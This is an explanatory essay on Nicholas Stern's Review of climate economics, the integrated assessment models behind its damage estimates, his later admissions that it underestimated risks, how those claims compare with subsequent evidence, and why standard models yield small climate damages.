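# Nicholas Stern's shift from cost-benefit modelling to risk management

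## The Stern Review and how climate cost-benefit models work

Nicholas Stern, a British economist, led the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the UK government. Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, commissioned it in 2005 to guide policy, and Stern published it in late 2006. Little in his career suggested that he would take a radical position. *Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman 2007), a report for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, lists his posts as chief economist of the World Bank, second permanent secretary at the Treasury and head of the Government Economic Service. Yet the review called for much larger and faster cuts in emissions than most economists then recommended. Stern based this partly on the kind of computer model those economists used, which compares the costs of climate change with the costs of preventing it.

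From 2008, Stern said that the Review had underestimated the risks. He later argued that the standard models almost rule out catastrophe, and that governments should treat climate policy as risk management.

The Review is best known for comparing the harm from climate change with the cost of limiting it. Stern's team estimated that under business as usual, with no new policies to cut emissions, the harm would equal 5 to 20 percent of the world's consumption a year. Stabilising greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent (ppm CO2e) would cost about 1 percent of world GDP a year. This unit converts methane, nitrous oxide and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the planet as much. The concentration was 280 ppm CO2e before industrialisation and 430 in 2006, according to the official notes to editors reproduced in Resilience's *Stern Review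 on the Economics of Climate Change*.

The 1 percent figure was a central estimate. It covers targets from 500 to 550 ppm CO2e and assumes that action starts immediately, according to the passage quoted in Dialogue Earth's *A Stern warning on global warming*. Dietz and Stern (2008), in *Why Economic Analysis Supports Strong Action on Climate Change*, give a range of three percentage points on either side, so at the low end cutting emissions would more than pay for itself.

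### From emissions to welfare

The estimate of harm came from an integrated assessment model (IAM), which links economic output, emissions, temperature and economic loss in one calculation. The main IAMs are PAGE, developed by Chris Hope at Cambridge; DICE, by William Nordhaus; and FUND, by Richard Tol. They differ in detail but follow the same steps, which Stern (2008) describes in *The Economics of Climate Change*, a lecture to the American Economic Association.

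The chain begins with emissions, which the modeller works out from an assumed path for population, output and technology. *A Robust Case for Strong Action to Reduce the Risks* (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007) puts the world's greenhouse gas emissions at over 40 billion tonnes of CO2e a year and the Earth's natural capacity to absorb them at about 5 billion, so the stock of gases in the atmosphere keeps growing until emissions fall by almost nine-tenths. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a century or more, so each year of delay raises the stock that later efforts start from.

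The stock determines the eventual warming. The key number here is climate sensitivity, the long-run rise in temperature that follows a doubling of greenhouse gases. The relation is roughly logarithmic:

T = S × log₂(M / 280)

T is warming in degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level, M is the stock in ppm CO2e, and S is climate sensitivity, which nobody knows exactly. If S is 3, a stock of 560 brings 3°C of warming, and a further doubling to 1,120 brings the total to 6°C.

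Next comes the damage function, the formula that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of output:

D = A × T^γ

D is the share of output lost, and A sets the scale. The damage exponent (γ) determines how fast losses grow with warming. Doubling the warming quadruples the loss if γ is 2 and multiplies it by eight if γ is 3. This one equation has to represent the damage from storms, floods, droughts, failed harvests and rising seas, and Stern came to think that the losses modellers calculated with it were far too small.

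What remains of output after damages, investment and the cost of cutting emissions is consumption. The last link puts a value on it. An extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and the elasticity of marginal utility (η) expresses how much more:

u′(c) = c^(−η)

Here c is consumption per person and u′(c) is the well-being that one more unit of it brings. If one person consumes five times as much as another, an extra pound is worth five times as much to the poorer person when η is 1, and 25 times as much when η is 2. Stern points out that with η at 2, a transfer from the richer person to the poorer would be worthwhile even if 96 percent of the money were lost in transit. η also sets the balance between generations and the degree of risk aversion. Stern looked for guidance on its value in tax policy, saving and people's behaviour towards risk, and found very little.

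The pure time discount rate (δ) lowers the weight of well-being only because it comes later. Well-being t years from now counts for this fraction of well-being today:

e^(−δt)

Stern's team set δ at 0.1 percent a year, and justified it only by the chance that an unrelated disaster might wipe out humanity. The discount rate on consumption is r = ηg + δ, where g is the growth rate of consumption per head. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, the Review's rate was 1.4 percent. The formula holds only for small changes around a given path of growth. If climate change is bad enough to slow growth, r falls too, so the right rate depends on the damage that the modeller is trying to value.

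Since every link is uncertain, an economist has to value many possible futures at once. Expected utility is the average of the well-being in each of them, weighted by its probability:

EU = Σᵢ pᵢ ∫ u(cᵢ(t)) e^(−δt) dt

where pᵢ is the probability of future i and u(cᵢ(t)) is the well-being from consumption in that future at time t. (The full models also add up across regions and people.)

The social cost of carbon (SCC) comes out of the same machinery. It is the money value of the present and future harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide:

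SCC = E ∫ [u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0))] e^(−δt) L(t) dt

L(t) is the consumption that people lose in year t because of the extra tonne, and E is the average across possible futures. The SCC's counterpart is the marginal abatement cost (MAC), the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to meet an emissions target. A MAC can be calculated from a target and knowledge of technology, without the full chain and the two ethical parameters that an SCC requires.

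### Many runs, one percentage

Before the Review, many modellers used a single best guess for each uncertain number. In the versions of DICE and FUND that Stern compares, climate sensitivity has a single value, although both models can also run on ranges. His team chose PAGE because uncertainty is central to its design. Each run picks a random value for every uncertain parameter from a range, then calculates the whole chain, and many runs together produce a range of possible futures. Hope chose the parameter ranges to span the disagreements in the scientific and economic literature, so for any given temperature PAGE's losses lie near the middle of those from other models. PAGE also includes a rough allowance for catastrophe. As Ackerman describes it, once warming passes a threshold that averages 5°C, the probability of an abrupt disaster rises by 10 percentage points with each further degree,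 and the disaster costs 5 to 20 percent of output.

The team then reduced all these runs to one figure. They calculated the expected utility of the futures with climate change, then found the starting level of consumption that would give the same expected utility if it grew steadily and with certainty. Economists call that level the balanced growth equivalent. The team did the same for a world without climate change, and the Review reports the percentage gap between the two levels as the loss. One can read it as the share of consumption that people would be willing to give up permanently to avoid climate change.

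Averaging well-being gives a different answer from averaging money. If there is an even chance of losing nothing or 40 percent of consumption, the average loss is 20 percent. But the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of about 22.5 percent when η is 1, and 25 percent when η is 2.

The treatment of risk in PAGE greatly affected the estimated loss. The Review's main case gave a loss of 10.9 percent. Dietz and Stern report that the loss drops to 3.5 percent with the same η and δ but no allowance for uncertainty. Part of that drop occurs because the ranges are skewed, with the most likely value well below the average. Stern notes that using averages instead of most likely values produces a smaller but still substantial drop. The effect of risk also depends on η and δ. With η at 2 and δ at 1.5 percent, including uncertainty raises the loss only from 0.6 to 1.1 percent, because the worst outcomes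 lie far in the future and these settings give the future little weight.

Each end of the "5 to 20 percent" range is an average over time, places and possible outcomes, so the range does not show the spread of the model runs. Stern explains that the team started from the main case of 10 to 11 percent. Leaving out effects that have no market price, such as damage to health, took off about 5 points and gave the lower end. A stronger response of the climate to emissions added 4 points to the main case, and allowing for the unequal harm to rich and poor added another 4 or 5, which brought the total to about 20. The team took that last adjustment from other studies rather than from PAGE, because they had not modelled it in any detail. The runs themselves varied more widely. In a near copy of the main case with an average loss of 10.4 percent, the 5–95 percent interval was 2.2 to 22.8 percent.

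The percentage is not a forecast for any particular year either. Stern estimated that, with η at 1 and δ at 0.1 percent, over nine-tenths of the loss of well-being falls after 2200. He soon came to think the whole set of figures was too low.

### Comparing two strategies, or finding the best one

Stern's team used PAGE to compare business as usual with stabilisation at 550 ppm CO2e. Stabilisation reduces the loss from 10 or 11 percent to around 1 percent, so it avoids a loss of 9 or 10 percent at a cost of about 1 percent. A comparison like this doesn't have to be very precise. Stern observes that the policy would still be a good deal if the avoided loss were only 3 or 4 percent.

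Nordhaus goes further with DICE, using it to search possible paths of emissions cuts for the one with the highest welfare after costs, which economists call optimisation. On that path the MAC equals the SCC. If the last tonne cut cost less than the harm it would have done, cutting another would raise welfare, and if it cost more, the cuts would have gone too far. The SCC on this path is also the "optimal carbon tax". According to Ackerman, Nordhaus's started at under $20 per ton of carbon, while the Review's SCC was $311. Running DICE with the Review's discount rate raised Nordhaus's figure to $159, so discounting explains a large part of the gap but leaves about half of the Review's figure unexplained.

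Stern considers IAMs "still less credible" for finding an optimum than for estimating damage. In earlier decades he had worked on optimal taxation and optimal growth, where he learned how much the answer can depend on simple assumptions about the form of preferences or technical progress, even before anyone chooses parameter values. The location of an optimum depends on how steeply damages and costs rise at every point, whereas the Review's main comparison depends only on which of two totals is bigger and by how much.

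But showing that 550 ppm CO2e beats doing nothing does not show that it beats 600, or a slower start. Robert Mendelsohn, an economist critical of the Review, complained that Stern had tested only one aggressive policy against business as usual. Dietz and Stern replied that a later chapter of the Review considered targets from 750 down to 400 ppm CO2e and compared the extra cost of each tightening with the extra benefit, expressed partly in money and partly in physical risks such as food and water shortages. The recommended range of 450 to 550 came from that comparison. Dietz and colleagues argue that cutting another tonne probably brings more benefit than it costs on a path heading above this range, and less on a path heading below it. That is a good answer to Mendelsohn, but it also means that Stern still weighed costs and benefits at the margin. He did so informally and arrived at a range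 of targets rather than a single optimum like Nordhaus's.

### The account of risks outside the model

Only Chapter 6 of the Review concentrates on IAMs. Four other chapters describe how warming would affect water, food, health and infrastructure in different parts of the world, without adding the effects into a total. Stern's team compared these effects with the cost of cutting emissions, and asked whether a premium of about 1 percent of GDP was worth paying to reduce such risks. Dietz and Stern called this "the simplest and the most important comparison". It is also an early form of Stern's later guardrail approach, which excludes paths with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe before choosing among the rest.

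The value of the premium depends on the odds, which the team drew largely from the UK's Hadley Centre, a climate research institute. Stern gives these chances, in percent, that eventual warming exceeds a given level:

| Stock held at (ppm CO2e) | Above 3°C | Above 4°C | Above 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| 550 | 69 | 24 | 7 |
| 650 | 94 | 58 | 24 |
| 750 | 99 | 82 | 47 |

Business as usual would probably take the stock of greenhouse gases to around 750 ppm CO2e or well beyond by 2100, giving roughly an even chance of more than 5°C of warming. The last ice age was about 5°C colder than today. Stern doubts that anyone can give a plausible total for the damage from that much warming, and instead describes the effects: most of the world's ice and snow gone, the major rivers that rise in the Himalayas in torrent in the wet season and dry for the rest of the year, more than half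 of all species probably lost, and people moving in such numbers that conflict would be likely.

A minister can weigh that description against 1 percent of GDP without choosing a value for η or δ. The ethical question still remains, because most of the people who would be spared the harm will live long after those who pay to prevent it. Dietz and Stern called it a conceptual mistake to present emissions cuts purely as risk management, since doing so may obscure the choice between generations.

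Stern says that the Review gave this account of risks "stronger weight in terms of space and emphasis" than it gave the modelling. Although he said this after critics had spent a year attacking the model, Dietz and colleagues had already called the modelling "supplementary" within months of publication. The caution goes back to the Review itself. An encyclopedia entry, *Stern Review*, quotes Stern's view that economists lack the information for "formally attaching numbers to all consequences, weighting them, and adding them all up". The Review does have more chapters on the risks than on the modelling, but his claim about emphasis is less convincing, because the Review's most famous sentence compares 5 to 20 percent with 1 percent, and the 5 to 20 percent figure rests mainly on PAGE.

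## What Stern said the Review had underestimated

On 4 January 2008, a little over a year after the Review came out, Stern told the American Economic Association that the Review had been "too cautious" in four parts of its modelling: the growth of emissions, the carbon cycle, climate sensitivity, and the damage done by a given rise in temperature.

The team had used the A2 emissions scenario, the second highest of four from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Ross Garnaut, an economist advising the Australian government, was now suggesting that the highest scenario, A1FI, best described business as usual, because China and India were growing fast and relied on coal. Stern agreed. He expected China's energy emissions to double by 2030, from 6 or 7 billion tonnes a year to between 12 and 15 billion. The stock of greenhouse gases was rising by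 about 2.5 ppm CO2e a year, and he thought that under business as usual it would rise by an average of well above 3 ppm a year over the century, perhaps 4 or more.

The carbon cycle determines how much of each year's emissions stays in the air. The team's main model runs assumed that land and oceans would keep absorbing carbon as well as before. A second set added some extra release from soils, plants and thawing permafrost, but by 2008 Stern thought these effects looked fairly small compared with what scientists then feared. They were concerned that the Amazon forest might collapse at 3 to 4°C of warming, the oceans might absorb less carbon, and the permafrost might release large amounts of methane.

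PAGE used a triangular distribution for climate sensitivity, which has fixed limits and so cannot produce extreme values. All its runs fell inside a range that the IPCC considered only 66 percent likely to contain the true value. Other studies included much higher values, and one very large computing exercise put the probability of a sensitivity above 8°C at 4.2 percent. Stern's team had also tried higher sensitivities but had not published the results, which Stern now thought might be relevant.

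Finally, the average loss in the model from 5°C of warming was about 5 percent of GDP. Stern called this very low, given the upheaval he expected at that temperature.

### Where the "50 percent" comes from

Taking the four together, Stern said that the Review had probably understated the risks of high damages "perhaps by 50 percent or more". He got this from a table of PAGE results. Each entry is the loss from climate change as a percentage of consumption, with the 5–95 percent interval in brackets:

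| Damage exponent (γ) | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 (2.2–22.8) | 6.0 (1.7–14.1) | 3.3 (0.9–7.8) |
| 2.5 | 16.5 (3.2–37.8) | 10.0 (2.3–24.5) | 5.2 (1.1–13.2) |
| 3 | 33.3 (4.5–73.0) | 29.3 (3.0–57.2) | 29.1 (1.7–35.1) |

The Review's main case corresponds closely to the top left entry. Raising γ from 2 to 2.5 increases the loss by 59 percent, from 10.4 to 16.5 percent. The same change increases the loss by 67 percent when η is 1.5 and by 58 percent when η is 2.

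Stern got the 50 percent by using a higher γ as a proxy for faster emissions, weaker sinks and a higher climate sensitivity, rather than putting these changes into PAGE. He reasoned that a steeper damage function and a wider spread of temperatures both make large losses more probable. That is reasonable as a rough illustration, but nothing in the science of sinks or sensitivity implies that γ should be 2.5, so the estimate rests on a judgement about which γ in the table to use. At γ = 3 the loss is more than three times the original.

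A small change in γ matters so much because its effect on the damage function grows with temperature. If two versions of the function give the same loss at 2.5°C, but one has a γ of 2 and the other 2.5, the second gives a loss 41 percent larger at 5°C and 73 percent larger at 7.5°C. Most of the difference therefore comes from the hottest runs, which economists know least about.

In the top row of the table, raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the loss by two-thirds, because a higher η gives less weight to future generations who will be richer. In the bottom row, where γ is 3, the same increase hardly changes the result, because some runs now end with people so poor that an extra pound would be worth an enormous amount to them, and a higher η gives those runs more weight. With both parameters at their highest, the loss of 29.1 percent is close to the top of its interval, so a few disastrous runs must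 account for most of it.

### A higher η and the same δ

Stern said that, with hindsight, he would start from a case further down the diagonal of the table, with a higher γ and a higher η. He saw this as accepting points from the economists Martin Weitzman of Harvard, who wanted more emphasis on risk, and Partha Dasgupta of Cambridge, who wanted more egalitarian values than η = 1 implies.

The two changes have opposite effects on the estimated loss. One step down the diagonal, to γ = 2.5 and η = 1.5, gives a loss of 10.0 percent, slightly less than the Review's 10.4. Another step gives 29.1 percent. The "50 percent or more" holds only if η is unchanged. With the settings Stern said he now preferred, the headline figure might barely have moved or might have nearly tripled, depending on how far down the diagonal he would go, which he did not say.

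Stern raised η mainly because of the weight the Review's settings gave to the very distant future. The share of the loss that occurs after 2200 is over 90 percent when η is 1, around 30 percent when it is 1.5 and around 10 percent when it is 2. Dasgupta complained instead that a low η together with a δ near zero can imply absurdly high rates of saving. In the simplest growth model, with no technical progress and δ at zero, the best share of income to save is 1/η, which is all of it when η is 1. Stern answered that technical progress changes the result a great deal. In a model he and James Mirrlees published in 1972, with η at 2 and technical progress of 3 percent a year, the best saving rate was between 19 and 29 percent. He still had some sympathy with the case for a higher η, but thought many people would find a value of 2 very egalitarian.

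He did not concede that the Review's δ was too low. He pointed out that a rate of 2 percent gives someone born in 1995 about half the weight of someone born in 1960, and he saw no ethical basis for that. He thought only one argument for a positive rate had some force, which was that people naturally care more about those closest to them, but he didn't think it helped much in deciding about the survival of the planet. If anything, he considered the Review's 0.1 percent rather high, since it implies about a 10 percent chance of extinction from unrelated causes within a century.

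Stern kept δ, but raising η from 1 to 2 increases the discount rate on consumption from 1.4 to 2.7 percent when growth is 1.3 percent. This was a concession to critics who said the Review discounted the future too little, although Stern made it through η, the parameter he considered open to debate.

### The interviews of 2008 and 2013

The admission reached a wider public in April 2008, when Stern spoke at an energy conference in London. Wynn (2008) reported for Reuters that, in an interview there on 16 April, Stern said emissions were growing much faster than his team had thought and "the absorptive capacity of the planet is less than we'd thought". He also said there was growing evidence that the oceans were becoming saturated with carbon dioxide. *Global warming risks underestimated, Stern report says* (Izundu, 2008) covered the same conference for the oil industry and also noted Stern's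 optimism about an international agreement.

In an interview published in the *Financial Times* the next day, he repeated that "we underestimated the damage associated with the temperature increases". According to AFP's *Stern review author paints bleaker picture on climate change* (2008), he added that his team had also underestimated the probability of those increases. He stood by the Review's estimate of the cost of cutting emissions, which he said later studies had found to be "roughly in the right ballpark", though he would now have stressed how much bad policy, such as making biofuel from grain, can raise that cost. About two months later, in June 2008, he raised the estimate from 1 to about 2 percent of GDP because he now wanted a tighter limit on the stock of greenhouse gases.

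Stern was less guarded in these interviews than in his lecture. In January he had said that the carbon cycle was "likely to weaken", but in April he told Reuters that the planet's capacity to absorb carbon had turned out to be smaller than expected. He also treated the new evidence as a vindication, and said that people who had accused him of scaremongering were "profoundly wrong".

Stern returned to the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2013. *Nicholas Stern* (Stewart and Elliott, 2013), in the *Guardian*, reported that he thought he should have been more "blunt" about the threat that rising temperatures posed to the economy. By early April he had gone further, saying that the Review had "badly estimated" the risks (quoted in Keating, 2013, *We still haven't explained how bad climate change is going to get*).

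He developed the point in a talk at the International Monetary Fund that spring. According to Scientific American's *Climate Change Worse Than Expected, Argues Lord Stern*, he said emissions were at the top end of the Review's projections, and he expected warming of 4 to 5°C even if governments kept their pledges from the 2010 UN conference in Cancún. He also called the economists' debate about discounting "purely awful", so he had not softened his position on δ.

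Also in 2013, Stern put the chance of warming of 4°C or more at 20 to 60 percent. The Hadley Centre odds give roughly that range for a greenhouse gas stock held at between 550 and 650 ppm CO2e, well below the 750 ppm that Stern had in 2008 expected under business as usual. By 2013 he was focusing less on the inputs that the Review had chosen and more on how economists build their models. Stern's *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* criticizes them in its subtitle for "gross underestimation of risk".

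### The anniversaries

Ten years after the Review, in a lecture on 27 October 2016, Stern said again that it had underestimated the risks and the costs of inaction. He claimed in the lecture slides (Stern, 2016, *Growth and Sustainability*) that its 700 pages contained "no analytical errors of substance", apart from a few typos, but said that the limits on concentrations and temperature should be tighter than the Review had suggested. He had also become more optimistic about the cost of action. Wind, solar and energy storage were improving so quickly that he now preferred to talk about investment and growth. Both changes strengthened the case for cutting emissions.

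Stern marked the Review's twentieth anniversary with two articles. In *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever* (2026), he writes that the argument that acting costs far less than not acting was strong in 2006 and is "even stronger now". In *The Stern Review* (2026), published in *Prospect* magazine, he writes that he now expects several tipping points at lower temperatures than he did in 2006. He considers these events so catastrophic that putting a percentage of GDP on them, the kind of figure that earned the Review much of its fame, "seems spurious".

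He also recalls in *Prospect* that in 2006 "we spoke of" cutting global emissions by 80 percent between 1990 and 2050, whereas the goal is now net zero by 2050. His recommendations have tightened by more than he remembers, because the cuts in his 2008 lecture were much smaller. In that lecture, holding the stock of greenhouse gases at 550 ppm CO2e required cutting emissions by about 30 percent between 2000 and 2050, while 500 ppm required 50 percent and 450 ppm required 70 percent.

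### Emissions since 2008

Stern's warning about emissions proved right for the first few years. By his figures, world emissions rose from about 41 billion tonnes of CO2e in 2005 to 50 billion in 2016, or roughly 1.8 percent a year. China's energy emissions had passed 12 billion tonnes by 2023, within the range he had expected for 2030. In 2016 he cited an estimate that Chinese coal use had peaked, but it later set new records.

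The projection for the whole century has been much less accurate. In 2008 Stern expected the stock of greenhouse gases to rise by well over 3 ppm CO2e a year on average. His own rounded figures show a rise from 430 ppm in 2006 to about 450 in 2016, or about 2 ppm a year, and he gave the current rate as just over 2.5. Even so, he warned in 2016 that weak action could take the stock past 850 ppm within a century, which would require an average rise of 4 ppm a year from 450.

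The UN now projects considerably less warming than Stern feared. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that governments' pledges, if carried out in full, would lead to 2.3 to 2.5°C. The IPCC's central estimates for the two older scenarios, published in 2007, were roughly 3.9°C above pre-industrial temperatures for A2 and 4.5°C for A1FI. On present policies, even A2, the scenario the Review used, was too high, and Stern's 2008 correction moved further from where the world now seems to be heading.

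Warming has about a two-thirds chance of staying below the UN's figure of 2.8°C, so the chance of reaching 4°C this century must be well under 20 percent, the bottom of Stern's 2013 range. It is not zero, because governments can abandon policies. Temperatures will also keep rising after 2100 unless net carbon dioxide emissions have stopped by then.

Some scientists think modellers should have dropped the highest scenarios years ago. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers were wrong to present RCP8.5, a later scenario about as extreme as A1FI, as business as usual. RCP8.5 assumed a huge expansion of coal that was becoming less plausible every year. The researchers who design scenarios for the next generation of climate models have since called such high emissions implausible, citing cheap renewables, climate policy and recent trends.

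In Stern's defence, he was describing a world without new policies, and governments have since adopted many, including several the Review called for. In 2016 he put 2030 emissions at 65 to 68 billion tonnes under business as usual and 55 to 60 billion under countries' pledges. The UN's figure for 2024 is just under 58 billion, so emissions have followed the pledges more closely than business as usual. Nobody can observe how emissions would have grown without those policies. But this defence is only partial, because in 2013 he predicted 4 to 5°C of warming even if countries kept their promises.

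With γ at 2, the loss in a year with 2.8°C of warming is about half the loss in a year with 3.9°C. If the same proportion applied to the whole calculation, the Review's main estimate would fall from about 10 percent to about 5, still several times the cost of acting. This adjustment is crude because most of the loss in the model comes after 2200, when the difference between the two paths could be larger or smaller.

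### Carbon sinks

In its Sixth Assessment (2021), the IPCC found that land and oceans had taken up a nearly constant share of the carbon dioxide people emitted over the previous six decades, about 56 percent a year. If that share fell to 46 percent, the amount left in the air each year would grow by almost a quarter.

Because emissions had grown enormously, a constant share meant that the sinks were absorbing far more carbon than before. This is hard to reconcile with Stern's statement in 2008 that the oceans were increasingly saturated. Part of the evidence at that time came from the Southern Ocean, where uptake had weakened during the 1990s, but later measurements showed that it had recovered by about 2012. Stern knew that he was ahead of the consensus. He told Wynn that the IPCC had to be cautious, but that someone asking about risk has to "go beyond" it. That is a fair way to approach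 possible dangers, but a poor reason to present early findings as established.

His forecast that the carbon cycle would weaken has held up better. The IPCC also expects land and ocean sinks to take up a smaller share of emissions the more carbon dioxide people emit. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated in 2025 that the effect of climate change on these sinks already accounts for about 8 percent of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960. Between 2023 and 2024 the concentration rose by 3.5 parts per million, the largest annual increase since modern measurements began. The World Meteorological Organization put this down partly to wildfires and weaker uptake by land and oceans in an exceptionally hot year. That is consistent with Stern's forecast, though a single year does not establish a trend.

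### Climate sensitivity

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. This supports Stern's criticism of PAGE, whose runs all fell within the IPCC's 2007 likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and so left out values that the IPCC still considers possible.

The IPCC's newer range gives less support to the odds Stern used when he argued directly from risks. For a stock of 550 ppm CO2e, the Hadley Centre's figures gave a 69 percent chance of more than 3°C of warming. With a central sensitivity of 3°C, the chance is slightly below even. For more than 4°C, the Hadley figure is 24 percent, while the IPCC's range suggests about one in six. The two are close only for more than 5°C, at 7 percent and around 5 percent. Stern called the Hadley odds "moderately conservative", but in hindsight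 they were not. The 8°C result he mentioned is now far outside the range the IPCC takes seriously.

Estimates of climate sensitivity published since 2021 still disagree. In 2023 James Hansen and colleagues argued for about 4.8°C, based largely on the climates of the distant past. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues used evidence from the last ice age, allowing for the pattern of cooling across the oceans, to estimate about 2.9°C, with an upper limit below the IPCC's. If Hansen is right, Stern was too cautious even in 2008, but most estimates are closer to Cooper's.

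### The charge of alarmism

Critics accused Stern of exaggeration from the start, and they now have a good case on emissions. They can also point to losses from extreme weather. In *Bad Science, Big Consequences*, the political scientist Pielke (2026) finds that these losses have run consistently below the Review's projection for two decades. For 2025, the projection was an annual average of more than $500 billion, and actual losses were about $200 billion.

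Pielke traces the error to how Stern's team extended a single study of past disasters by the risk modeller Robert Muir-Wood and colleagues. The team assumed that losses would grow faster than the economy, by 2 percent a year at first and then by 3, 4, 5 and 6 percent in successive decades. Muir-Wood's group had made no projections, and Pielke could find no source for the acceleration. He had published much the same criticism in 2007 and says other researchers ignored it.

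His complaint that the team turned a 1 percent trend in the study into 2 percent looks weaker. The sentence he quotes, which calls the increase since 1970 significant "at 1%", may well refer to statistical significance, not a growth rate. In its 2007 report, the IPCC read the same study as showing a 2 percent annual increase since 1970. It also warned that the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons had influenced the result, and there was no significant trend over the full period from 1950. The starting rate was therefore selective, though probably not a misreading. The acceleration is harder to defend, and the Review's comment that its figures were "likely underestimates" looks worse now than it did then.

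Pielke also says that people took the Review to show that almost any cost was worth bearing. Stern's team recommended spending about 1 percent of GDP and rejected the tightest targets partly because of their cost.

The disaster projection comes from one of the four chapters on physical effects, the part of the Review that Stern calls the main plank of his argument, so he cannot dismiss the error as a problem with a supplementary model. The error is much weaker evidence about the 5 to 20 percent estimate, which depends mostly on losses after 2200, in a climate much hotter than any that people have lived through. Two decades of storms and floods at around 1°C of warming cannot show whether the damage function is right at 4 or 5°C.

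## Why standard models produce small climate damages

In 2013 Stern argued in the *Journal of Economic Literature* that economists build small damages into their models before running them. He wrote the core of a typical IAM as a single equation:

H = f(t) × (1 − D(T)) × F(K, N, L)

H is a year's output. The production function F gives the output an economy can get from its capital K, labour N and land L. Technical progress multiplies this by f(t), which grows over time, often at a steady rate g, so that f(t) = f(0)e^(gt). D(T) is the damage function, and 1 − D(T) is the share of output left after warming of T degrees.

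Stern attributes the small results to four assumptions in the models: climate change does not affect the underlying drivers of growth, it damages only current output, even large temperature increases cause modest damage, and the range of possible outcomes is narrow.

The growth assumption is in f(t), which depends only on the date, so technology in the model improves as fast in a world 6°C warmer as in a stable climate. Economists call such growth exogenous, meaning it is set outside the model. Stern finds this assumption "simply not credible" if warming has wrecked infrastructure and set off mass migration and war.

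The damage term depends only on the current year's temperature. If a flood ruins a city, output falls that year, but the next year the model economy has the same land and workers as if the flood had never happened. The loss reduces later capital only because people save less when their income falls, and this effect is usually small.

The other two complaints concern the numbers modellers put into the equation. Most choose a damage function, D(T), that stays low even at high temperatures, and most use single values or narrow ranges for what they don't know. Even PAGE, whose ranges span the results of earlier models, leaves out any possibility that all those models leave out. Stern thinks a model can produce futures as bad as the ones scientists describe only if growth, temperature and damage all vary widely.

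Some models do not fit the equation. In FUND, damages also depend on output, and the WITCH model generates some technical progress internally. Stern acknowledges these exceptions and says the main problem is the combination of exogenous growth and weak damages.

### A century of growth

To show what this combination does, Stern calculated output after 100 years for an economy that starts at 100:

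| Growth per year | No loss | 5% loss | 10% loss | 20% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 256 | 243 | 216 | 135 |
| 2% | 724 | 688 | 652 | 579 | 362 |
| 3% | 1,922 | 1,826 | 1,730 | 1,538 | 961 |

At 2 percent growth, output rises from 100 to 724 over 100 years. If climate change then destroys half of it, 362 remains, and people are still more than three times as rich as they were at the start. Output doubles every 35 years at this rate, so losing half of it in year 100 returns the economy to its level in year 65. The loss would have to exceed 86 percent to leave people poorer than they were at the start.

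A lasting cut in growth can do more harm than a one-time loss of output. If output starts at 100 and grows 2 percent a year, it reaches 724 after a century. If warming cuts growth to 1 percent, output reaches only 270, which is 63 percent lower. Even a cut to 1.3 percent leaves output in year 100 about as low as a one-time halving would, and the gap keeps widening afterwards. These calculations don't establish whether warming slows growth, but a modeller who assumes it doesn't has excluded much of the possible damage in advance.

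Exogenous growth also keeps the discount rate high, which lowers the value of future losses. With η at 2 and δ at 0.1 percent, the rate is 4.1 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year. If consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year, the rate is −1.9 percent, and a loss to future people counts for more than the same loss now. Stern rejects market interest rates as a guide because they may reflect expectations of growth that climate change would overturn.

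### How modellers arrive at the numbers

According to Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor's *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (2021), 3°C of warming costs about 2.1 percent of GDP in DICE, and 6°C costs 8.5 percent. These figures imply that damages rise roughly with the square of warming (an exponent, γ, of about 2). With 6°C of warming, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would reach a given level of GDP four and a half years later than it otherwise would. FUND's damages are lower still, at around 1 to 2 percent of GDP for 5°C.

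Frank Ackerman and two colleagues extended the curve in an earlier version of DICE and found that output fell by half only at about 19°C. The reason lies in the formula for the share of output that survives, which the MIT economist Robert Pindyck sets out in *Climate Change Policy* (2013):

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

If π₁ is zero, half of output is lost when π₂T² equals 1. For that to happen at 19°C, π₂ must be about 0.0028. The fraction of output that remains gets smaller as T rises but never reaches zero, so no temperature can stop production altogether in the model. Yet people die of overheating when heat and humidity together push the "wet-bulb" temperature above 35°C, and Stern cites an estimate that 11 to 12°C of global warming would bring such conditions to the places where most people now live.

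The Review had the same problem. In its worst case, warming exceeded 8°C by 2200 and the loss was 35 percent of GDP. With growth of 1.3 percent a year, consumption per head rises about thirteenfold in two centuries, so even after that loss people would be more than eight times as rich as today.

Modellers often fit the damage function to current temperatures and one other point, so its shape at higher temperatures is almost entirely their choice. Because the curve must pass through that point, a higher exponent γ lowers the losses at temperatures below it.

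Pindyck criticizes the damage functions more harshly than Stern does, calling them "completely made up". He writes that most modellers choose parameters that give a loss of 1 or 2 percent of GDP at 2°C of warming and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4°C. Nordhaus supported his choice by citing an IPCC statement that 4°C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of GDP, but the IPCC had taken those figures from its own survey of integrated assessment models.

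Some of the research behind the damage estimates is also likely to find small effects. Economists have compared places with different average temperatures, such as Helsinki and Madrid, to estimate what a warmer climate costs. Stern objects that most of the danger comes from floods, storms and droughts, which depend on the climate of the whole planet. Other studies focus on farming. Agriculture makes up about 15 percent of India's GDP, so a 20 percent fall in yields appears as a loss of only 3 percent of GDP. That figure omits a failed monsoon, changes in the rivers and the movement of people who can no longer farm. A sector's share of GDP is also a poor measure of how much harm its failure would do.

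### Four channels of lasting damage

Stern suggests four ways to put lasting damage into a growth model.

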